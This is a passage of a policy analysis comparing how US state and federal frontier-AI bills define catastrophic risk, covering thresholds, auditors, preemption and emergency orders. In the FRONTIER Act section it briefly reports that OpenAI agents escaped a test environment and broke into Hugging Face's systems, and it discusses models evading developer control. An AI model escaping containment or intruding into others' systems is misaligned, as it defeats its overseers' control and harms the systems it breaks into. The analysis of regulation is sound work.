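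Secondhand accounts of the bill gave three different damage thresholds. House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis by nonpartisan staff for Michigan legislators, gave $1.0 million instead of the correct $1 billion. A July news article, *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025), gave $100 million. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, a report on the committee's hearing, had the correct amount but used New York's term, "critical harm". These are probably slips, but a $1 million threshold would have changed the bill greatly.

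At that hearing, a witness warned that little time was left to get ahead of the technology. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill. Its commentary *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicted that Lightner's proposals would drive AI development out of the state, likely to China or other Asian economies. However, the bill covers only companies that spend $100 million a year on computing, and few of those could have been in Michigan.

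HB 4668 has not left committee, so Lightner's text still has the 100-person threshold that California and New York have since abandoned. BillTrack50's *MI HB4668* lists September 18, 2025 as the date of the bill's latest stage, and CSIS described it in mid-2026 as "not close to final approval". The legislature's term ends at the end of the year, and the bill will lapse unless legislators pass it in December.

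### Massachusetts copies SB 53 in nine days

Massachusetts legislators had the finished California law to work from. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and S.2630, the Massachusetts frontier bill in the CSIS comparison, was filed on October 8. A joint committee on technology sent the bill to the Senate on October 16.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) copies California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, along with the section on lost share value. It also uses the California law's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for its new chapter and renames CalCompute as MassCompute.

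S.2630 replaced S.37, which Senator Barry Finegold filed on January 17, 2025, according to the bill text published by the Massachusetts Legislature. Finegold's summary, also published by the Legislature, says S.37 would have required the highest-risk models to have a "killswitch" that could promptly shut down the system and any spinoffs. CSIS traces that idea to SB 1047 and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. So the Massachusetts committee dropped the approach of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and adopted that of the California bill that had just become law.

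The duties and penalties attached to the definition also matched California's, except that developers would have sent their reports to the attorney general instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

### The Senate's version, and a change of one person

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put a revised version into its economic development bill, S.3178. The text published by the Massachusetts Legislature sets the thresholds at "not less than 50 people" for casualties and "not less than" $1 billion for damage. An accident that killed exactly 50 people would meet the casualty threshold in the Massachusetts bill but not in California, New York or Illinois.

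This looks like a drafting habit rather than a policy decision. S.2630 gave a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework. The Senate version requires the developer to publish it "not less than 30 days after" the change, which turns a deadline into a minimum wait. If the drafters added "not less than" there without noticing its effect, they may well have done the same with the 50-person threshold.

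The difference would hardly matter in practice, because nobody can predict the casualties of a future accident to within one person. But Massachusetts no longer had California's exact definition, though its senators had shown no sign of wanting a different one.

The Senate made larger changes to the provisions that use the definition:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so would releasing them by accident.
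- Losing control of a model would count if it caused death or injury, as in California, but also if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".
- A developer's framework would have to cover whether its models can automate AI research, and whether that ability increases the potential for catastrophic risk.

The Massachusetts Senate's version combined California's definition with provisions from New York's amended law. A framework would have to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks, and penalties would rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

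### Outside evaluators for each type of catastrophic risk

Two amendments in the Massachusetts Legislature would have given the definition a bigger role. Representative Mark Cusack proposed *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which contains California's definition unchanged. Senator Michael Rush offered the additions in *Senate No. 3224* (2026) on July 23. Both amendments would have required large frontier developers to publish regular reports on the catastrophic risks of their models and to hire an auditor every year. The audit rules closely follow those in Illinois's SB 315.

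Both amendments would also have required an independent evaluation of the models themselves, which SB 315 does not. The evaluator would assess each catastrophic risk, review the developer's latest risk report and state whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to apply the statutory definition directly to a model and decide for itself what makes a risk "material", whereas an Illinois auditor can do much of its work by checking whether a company followed its own framework.

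Rush's amendment refers to each "type" or "category" of catastrophic risk but doesn't list them. The three harm pathways are the obvious candidates, but the second covers both cyberattacks and crimes such as murder and theft, which call for different tests. An evaluator would have to decide whether to treat the second pathway as one category or several.

The amendment also used the definition to separate mandatory evaluations from voluntary ones. Evaluations would be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that could kill at least 50 people. For injuries, property damage and other harms that "do not meet the definition of catastrophic risk", the attorney general would only explore licensing independent evaluators.

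| | S.2630, October 2025 | Cusack's House amendment | Senate bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | 50 or more |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | $1 billion or more |
| Pathways, single-incident rule and exclusions | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue from AI, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Over $500 million in revenue |
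| Unauthorized access to model weights | An incident only if it causes death or injury | Always an incident | Always an incident |
| Outside review | Optional | Annual audit, and an evaluation at least every 180 days | Optional; Rush's amendment would add an annual audit and an evaluation at least every 120 days |

The Massachusetts Senate passed S.3178 on July 24. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that the package included AI regulations. In a statement on state senator Will Brownsberger's web page *Economic Development Bill*, Finegold said the bill would foster innovation "while ensuring catastrophic risk never occurs". The bill cannot ensure that because, like SB 53, it lets companies release a model that poses such a risk.

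The published text of Rush's amendment does not record a vote. But Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, wrote in August that legislators were seeking "the nation's most stringent state-level safeguards" for AI, which fits the bill much better if it includes Rush's evaluations. OpenAI's warning is also consistent with its plan for large states to mirror each other. With those evaluations in the bill, a developer that already has an Illinois audit would need a separate evaluation for Massachusetts several times a year.

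The package then moved to negotiations with the House. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, reported that new rules let legislators vote on negotiated bills after the end of July, when formal sessions used to stop. Katzen (2026), in *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, reported no roll-call votes in either chamber in the week of November 23. The frontier provisions therefore seem to have been unresolved in early December.

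### Utah adds a separate risk to children

Utah's HB 286 addressed both catastrophic risk and child safety. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, unveiled it on January 19, 2026, and Senator Michael McKell was its Senate sponsor. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about "covered risks". A substitute version from January 28 required both public safety plans and child protection plans.

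The bill treated catastrophic harm and child safety separately. According to an automated summary from the Better Utah Institute, a large developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for catastrophic harm, such as AI contributing to weapons attacks or major cyberattacks. It would have needed a separate child protection plan only if it operated a chatbot that minors were likely to use. BillTrack50 likewise describes two kinds of reportable incident, catastrophic and child safety.

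This separation makes sense because the two kinds of harm differ so much in size. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm is a child safety problem, but it is nowhere near a catastrophe of 50 deaths. A single definition covering both would have needed a much lower threshold, and developers would have had to assess many more risks as catastrophic. Illinois's SB 3261 likewise kept California's definition and added child protection duties alongside it.

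The Better Utah Institute's summary gives weapons and cyberattacks as examples, which match California's pathways. Neither that summary nor BillTrack50's includes a casualty figure, so the summaries don't show whether Utah's bill also uses California's numerical thresholds.

When promoting HB 286 and a companion bill on chatbots, Fiefia emphasized children, telling the Deseret News (2026) that AI was already affecting them and that regulation lagged behind. Utah Policy's announcement of HB 286, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill. Because the bill covers both child protection and catastrophic risk, people who care about only one could support it, so the figure is weak evidence of what Utahns thought of a catastrophic-risk law.

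The Deseret News reported that some of Utah's AI policy experts worried the proposals might stifle progress and bring the state into conflict with the Trump administration. The White House opposed HB 286, even though a Republican had sponsored it in a Republican state. CSIS says the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI in general, so the White House was probably not objecting to Utah's definition in particular.

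On March 6, 2026, the Utah House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed. White House pressure may well have contributed to the bill's failure, but Utah's sessions last only 45 days, and bills often run out of time.

### Minnesota lowers the numbers

Minnesota's HF 4532, which went to the House commerce committee on March 23, 2026, had much lower thresholds than any of the other bills. *HF4532*, an automated summary on the bill-tracking site track.mn, describes "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 25 or more people, or at least $1 million in damage, caused or enabled by an AI model. The definition also includes serious mental injury.

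Much of the rest of the Minnesota bill matches the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. A developer could not deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and could face penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York had agreed to drop the ban and the larger penalties three months before the Minnesota bill appeared. The Minnesota bill also went further than New York ever had by covering anyone who had trained at least one AI model and letting injured people sue.

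With the damage threshold lowered to $1 million, "critical harm" would include many ordinary frauds and industrial accidents, and even a small company would need to consider them before releasing a model. For example, if an AI agent defrauded people of $15,000 each, and a court could add the losses together, 67 victims would be enough to meet the threshold, compared with more than 66,000 under the RAISE Act.

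The ban, the reporting deadline and both penalties match too closely to be a coincidence, although an automated summary is not reliable evidence of a bill's exact wording. The tracker lists no action after the bill's referral to committee.

### What the stalled bills can and cannot show

The wording of these bills depended partly on timing. Before SB 53 became law, sponsors in Illinois, Michigan and New York each wrote a slightly different definition around the figure of 100 people. After Newsom signed it, legislators elsewhere could copy a finished text that he and several large AI companies had already had the chance to contest, and Massachusetts did so almost at once.

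Sponsors' choice of definition also seems to have depended on its purpose. For disclosure laws, they copied California's definition. For a ban on deployment in Minnesota and immunity from lawsuits in Illinois's SB 3444, they returned to the definition that New York had abandoned. SB 3261 is an exception because it attached a ban to California's wording. Three bills are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that California's definition had not displaced competing definitions by the spring of 2026.

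CSIS concludes that the strictest state approaches failed while more moderate ones became law. Minnesota's bill and SB 1047 fit that pattern, but Utah's disclosure bill failed, and Illinois enacted mandatory audits that California and New York had left out. The definition of catastrophic harm does not explain which bills passed either, because Illinois and Massachusetts started with the same definition, and only Illinois has a law.

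The reported objections in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah were about regulatory burdens, confusion between states and conflict with the federal government. None was about the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Legislators and companies may have accepted those numbers, or they may have seen little point in arguing over them when the bills themselves were in doubt, so the lack of complaint is weak evidence of agreement.

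Introducing a bill is weak evidence too, since one legislator can do it and copying a definition takes little effort. The Massachusetts Senate's vote is stronger evidence because a whole chamber approved the text. But the bill, S.3178, was a $575 million package with 365 policy sections, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). A senator who wanted the spending also had to vote for the definition of catastrophic risk.

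## The House bills: the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

In the summer of 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought California's definition of catastrophic risk to Congress. On June 4, they released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept the state thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but changed much of the wording around them. On July 23, they introduced its core provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with a definition much closer to California's. The bill was apparently still in committee in early December.

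Both texts would use the definition for more than disclosure requirements. Licensed private bodies, or independent verification organizations (IVOs), would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would also let the federal government suspend a model because of such a risk, and would use the definition to determine what states could no longer regulate.

### The June draft: the same numbers in looser wording

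The discussion draft was 269 pages long, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of it dealt with education, layoffs, cybersecurity and research, but its first title covered frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, wrote that the drafters had copied some of its transparency rules "almost verbatim" from SB 53.

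The House bills adapted the definition more freely. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk", its thresholds and, with small changes, its three harm pathways. The harm must occur "as a result of a frontier model" doing one of those three things.

The draft lacks the single-incident rule, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Without that rule, a regulator could add together the losses of 100,000 people defrauded by an AI agent, and the total could meet the threshold. The draft also doesn't limit the period over which harm can be added up. If a widely used model, acting on its own, seriously injured one person a week in unrelated events, the number injured would pass 50 within a year.

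The definition may also have been narrowed by replacing SB 53's requirement that a developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm with the phrase "as a result of." Courts often read that phrase to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise. A model that gave useful help to a terrorist who could have managed without it might therefore meet California's test but not the new one.

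The draft also kept only one of California's three exclusions, the one for lawful activity of the federal government. It left out the exclusion for public information, but this made little difference because the weapons pathway already required help that was "not publicly available". It also left out the rule on lost share value, which could have mattered more because investors' losses might then have counted.

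Some of these omissions look like hasty cuts. The third pathway refers to a model evading the control of "such developer", but the definition doesn't mention a developer earlier. The drafters probably shortened a fuller version that opened, like SB 53's definition, with the frontier developer's activities.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition against SB 53

Most of the missing parts returned seven weeks later in the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

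| Part of the definition | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Causal link | "Materially contribute" | "As a result of" | "Materially contribute" |
| Single-incident rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level | Not publicly available | Not publicly available |
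| Kinds of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same as SB 53 | Same, plus cyber weapons |
| Crime pathway | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful human oversight or intervention | No meaningful human oversight or intervention |
| Evading control | Pathway | Pathway | Pathway |
| Exclusions | Public information, federal activity, combination with other software | Federal activity | Same as SB 53 |
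| Lost share value | Does not count | Not addressed | Does not count |

The FRONTIER Act copies all three of California's exclusions almost word for word, and moves the rule on lost share value into its definition of property. In the crime pathway, it drops "supervision" from California's list, which should hardly matter because a model under human supervision is usually under human oversight too. Two differences in the weapons pathway matter more.

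The first change is from "expert-level" assistance to assistance that is "not publicly available". The test in the House wording is whether people could get the help elsewhere, rather than how skilled it is, so it covers some modest help. For example, someone's attempt to make a nerve agent might keep failing until a chatbot suggests a correction that any chemistry student might have thought of. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that this wasn't expert-level help. That argument would be irrelevant under the FRONTIER Act, and the public can't look up advice about one person's failed batch.

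But the House wording might also leave out some expert help. California's exclusion for public information doesn't count other companies' chatbots as a public source, but the House phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit. If anyone can download an open model that gives expert help with a pathogen, another developer could argue that the same help from its own model is publicly available. A court might well reject this argument, because the FRONTIER Act also contains California's exclusion, whose limit would be pointless if the weapons pathway had already exempted the output of other companies' chatbots. The drafters could have removed the doubt by repeating the limit in the weapons pathway.

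The second difference is the addition of cyber weapons, which covers many of the human-directed cyberattacks that SB 53 leaves out. A model that wrote a gang's malware would have helped develop a cyber weapon, so it would not matter who directed the attacks.

How far this goes depends on what counts as a cyber weapon, which the bill doesn't define. Malware that shuts down a power grid surely qualifies, but a developer might argue that ordinary ransomware is a tool for extortion and not a weapon. The requirement that the help be "not publicly available" would exclude little, since a newly written program or a newly discovered software flaw isn't public. The $1 billion threshold and the single-incident rule would narrow the provision the most. A gang that used one program to extort 5,000 companies separately could cause far more than $1 billion in damage without any single incident reaching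 that amount.

Bullock reports that Trahan decided to support the June draft because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April that has exceptional hacking abilities. Yet the draft's weapons pathway did not mention cyber weapons, which the sponsors added only in July.

The FRONTIER Act also widens the list of critical safety incidents. Unlike in California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody is hurt. In the week the bill was introduced, it emerged that OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would probably have had to report that as a loss of control under the House bill, but not under the equivalent clause in California, because no injuries were reported.

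Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, instead of the 15 days that the June draft had taken from California. The June draft also included one broader category of incident, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which might have covered every successful attempt to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The sponsors removed that category in July.

### When benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk

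Both House texts introduce a term that none of the state laws contains, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches that level if its safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The assessor must consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk.

One natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. The assessor multiplies the size of each possible benefit and catastrophe by its probability, then compares the total benefits with the total harms. Suppose a model will bring $1 billion in benefits but might help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the attack would count as $1 trillion in harm, and the model would pass as long as the chance of the attack was below 1 in 1,000. For a model with $100 billion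 in benefits, the limit would rise to 1 in 10.

Few people would accept a 1-in-10 chance of 100,000 deaths, so an assessor would presumably not apply the arithmetic mechanically. The words "taking into consideration" allow an assessor to treat a catastrophe as worse than many small losses that add up to the same total. But neither text specifies whose benefits count, over how many years, or whether they include the developer's own profits. Neither requires a developer that already passes to add another safeguard, even an inexpensive one that would remove most of the remaining risk.

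This comparison favors the developer because it counts benefits of any size but only harms that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model were likely to cause an accident that killed 40 people, those deaths would not count against it. Neither would deepfakes, privacy violations or job losses. An assessor could, however, count the few minutes a day that the model saved each of millions of people.

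By restoring the single-incident rule, the FRONTIER Act tilted the comparison further toward the model's benefits. An assessor could have weighed the losses of 100,000 defrauded people against those benefits under the June draft, but under the FRONTIER Act the losses would count only if the frauds formed one incident.

Some state bills also had tests for whether a risk was acceptable, but these were vaguer. The bans in New York's RAISE Act of June 2025 and Illinois's SB 3261 depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable", without specifying what to weigh against it. The House standard identifies the two things to compare, but neither House text directly prohibits releasing a model that fails the test.

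### The IVOs and the very largest developers

The June draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an IVO twice a year to check its compliance and assess its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act splits this work between ordinary auditors and IVOs, and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also take on the duties of the tier before.

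| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Reports on new models; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Safety framework; yearly audit of compliance with it; summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
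| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

The middle tier's audit closely resembles the one in Illinois's SB 315, and an auditor can usually complete it without deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

An IVO would have to examine the company's framework, governance and safeguards, including safeguards for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would report on whether these achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. If they don't, the IVO would recommend corrections. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.

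IVOs rather than government officials would make this judgment, but each would need a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would first have to approve its methods. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Bullock expects Illinois's SB 315 to produce a "race to the bottom", because AI companies choose and pay their auditors and will favor undemanding ones. Developers would choose their IVOs too, but the risk of losing their licenses should make IVOs more careful than the Illinois auditors, who need no license.

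The June draft would have required IVOs to assess "each category" of catastrophic risk in the definition separately. That would have partly settled what the categories are, a question Senator Rush's amendment in Massachusetts left open. The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement, so an IVO could give a single overall verdict that outsiders would find harder to check.

Both texts also use the definition to protect IVOs from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materializes in a model that a licensed IVO has assessed, victims could sue the IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. As in Illinois's SB 3444, the protection covers only larger disasters, so a careless IVO would be immune if a model it had approved helped someone kill 51 people, but might not be if 40 people died.

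Bullock found that under the June draft, a developer that hired its IVO and handed over its records might not have had to act on the IVO's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this enforcement gap. It would require regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, but the penalties it lists are still for violations such as refusing access or failing to report. It has no penalty for failing the benefit-against-risk test.

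### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. If an IVO finds that a model fails the test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without an IVO's referral, and against any frontier developer, including small ones. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

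The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is odd because a model can pose a present risk of a disaster that is years away. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that currently poses a material risk of killing more than 50 people in one incident. A court would probably expect something more urgent, given the word "imminent", but the wording leaves room for dispute.

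The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits, and so could suspend a model over its catastrophic risk even if an IVO had found that its benefits outweigh that risk. The Secretary's power to suspend would depend on the definition alone, so the vagueness of "material" would matter far more than it does in a reporting law.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. One case shows why developers might want that. According to Bullock, the Trump administration used export controls on June 12 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He objected that the government used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The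 FRONTIER Act would guarantee a hearing and eventual court review, although a future administration might avoid these limits by giving a different reason for restricting a model.

### Who could change the numbers

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the computing cutoff for frontier models and the revenue and spending cutoffs for the two upper tiers. The Under Secretary must review these cutoffs at least every two years. The Act does not let the Under Secretary change the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so only Congress could change them.

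The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the computing-power cutoff but not to lower it. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the cutoff.

The Under Secretary must also consider inflation, but only for the cutoffs that determine which companies the bill covers. The bill provides no adjustment for the $1 billion damage threshold, so as prices rise, the definition would slowly widen to include smaller real losses unless Congress acted.

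The June draft did not allow regulators to change the harm thresholds either. Officials could have recommended new definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, much as California's Department of Technology can, but not of catastrophic risk. They could also have issued rules on how companies assess catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Such rules could partly define the word "material" without changing the thresholds, for example by establishing how likely a disaster must be before a company has to plan for it.

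The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for not writing today's technical safety standards into statute, where they would soon become outdated. That is a sensible reason to leave testing methods to regulators, but it applies less to the harm thresholds, because 51 deaths will be as serious in ten years as they are now.

### Preemption in the June draft

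The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have exempted generally applicable laws, common law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

This clause applied to state laws that regulated development, and it did not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would have suspended all three, along with any future state laws regulating development.

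Bullock argued that the clause would reach well beyond the three frontier laws and others like them. Some commentators read it that narrowly, but he doubted that a court would. He expected judges to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The Court struck down California's restriction on sales of certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, a power that federal law reserved to the federal government. On the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots might be struck down if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

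He listed laws that would almost certainly be invalidated, including Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013, and Colorado's SB 189, which replaced that state's law on algorithmic bias. None of these depends on a threshold of 50 deaths. Child safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's, were in doubt.

This breadth was the main reason Bullock judged the draft "net-negative" as written, even though he also called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. He had several reasons for liking the rest of it:

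- The Commerce Department could write detailed rules. California cannot realistically make a company say more than the minimum, and he cited the "barebones" framework published by Elon Musk's company xAI.
- Licensed IVOs could make audits meaningful in a way that Illinois lacks the resources to do.
- The federal government needs to build expertise before AI becomes a larger national security problem, because it can't do so within months.

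He weighed these against the state laws that the draft would block in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He sees the three existing laws as foundations for stricter ones, which he expects states to pass as the risks become harder to deny. States have found it much easier to legislate on AI than Congress has, so he feared that the draft would lock in a 2026 standard indefinitely.

The three-year limit weakens that last point, since states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the clause. But three years is a long time in AI, and the draft's own transparency section would have expired at the same time. Bullock's forecast of stricter state laws is also uncertain, since the strictest frontier bills in Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota have all stalled so far. His argument about the breadth of the clause is stronger because it rests on the draft's wording and on how courts have read similar laws.

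He wrote that it would be a "very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace only the states' rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

### Preemption in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill moves a long way toward that trade. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about frontier risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The first two depend on the definition. For example, a state could not make a developer disclose how it manages catastrophic risks or hire an outside auditor to check.

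The states could still regulate below the federal threshold. A law that required companies to explain how they prevent accidents harming between 10 and 50 people would fall outside the definition, and so presumably outside the ban. So would a law about thousands of separate small frauds, because of the single-incident rule. The June draft might have invalidated either law for regulating development. However, the new reference to cyber weapons would stop states from requiring disclosures about the risk of major attacks with AI-written malware.

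The incident-reporting clause is looser. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include "catastrophic harm", which the bill never defines. A state might therefore be unable to make developers report an accident that injured a single adult, even though that is far too small to be a catastrophic risk. The bill exempts laws that protect minors, generally applicable laws, rules for those who use or deploy AI, and a state government's own use of AI.

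Whether the three existing state laws would survive depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal law, all three would survive. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws, which fits this reading. But "new" could also mean anything beyond what the federal law requires. The ban applies to laws that states "adopt or enforce", and "enforce" makes more sense if the ban is meant to override some existing laws. The sponsors' promise of a single national standard also supports this broader reading.

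On the first reading, developers would have to comply with the federal law as well as those of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois might then let them follow the federal rules instead of its own, since the FRONTIER Act's definition is probably close enough to meet SB 315's test of equivalence on catastrophic risk. On the second reading, the states could enforce their laws only where they duplicate the federal law, and Illinois would have no choice about letting developers follow the federal rules.

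Some companies would escape important duties on the second reading. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework in California, but its spending would be too low to require one under the FRONTIER Act. Other companies would gain duties, such as a startup with little revenue but billions of dollars in investment.

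State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive either way, because they aren't among the three areas. Those protections matter because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The June draft had one, but it protected only employees who reported a violation of federal AI law. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a danger even if no law has been broken.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June clause's, but it has no expiry date. A state that wanted stricter rules on catastrophic risk would have to persuade Congress to change the law instead of waiting three years for the preemption to end.

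### Opposition and the sponsors' replies

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the commission's objection that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock thought the commission's criticism was misguided and asked which bill did meet the moment if this one did not.

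The draft also offered little to those who wanted Congress to override state laws while requiring less of companies. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked many more state AI laws without replacing them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, another law firm's briefing, cited opposition from some in industry and Congress, and reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

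The sponsors presented the draft as a starting point, and the July bill addresses some of the criticism. It limits preemption to three areas, protects state laws on children and adds the emergency orders. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored both the draft and the bill, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with the improvements. Trahan said in the same announcement that the bill would protect the public from catastrophic risks while giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but argued that Congress needed something it could pass.

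The sponsors said much less about the definition. Their announcement repeatedly mentions catastrophic risk but doesn't give the thresholds or explain why the single-incident rule came back. The simplest explanation for its return is that the state text was available and large developers were already using it in California.

The FRONTIER Act is weaker than the June draft on funding. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that was to license the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to the new Under Secretary, whose office it creates in a single line of its definitions, and authorizes no funding beyond registration fees. An under-resourced office would struggle to review IVOs' methods for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, and the standard depends on that review.

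The bill came seven weeks after the draft, a speed fairly described by the title of *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, but progress then slowed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, and it still listed no further action in September. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, according to *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

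After the Hugging Face break-in, Subramanyam pressed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had a floor vote since. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

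## Anthropic's proposals: the same numbers as a condition for blocking a model

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was showing congressional offices its own draft bill. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The draft used California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but as a condition the federal government would have to meet before blocking a model. AI safety advocates objected strongly, and within days Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill.

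### The June framework

The draft grew out of the *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy paper that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The company had previously focused on disclosure laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that rules written before the risks were clear might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would provide evidence for better laws later. Quartz (2026) reported that by June the company wanted "more serious and binding regulation".

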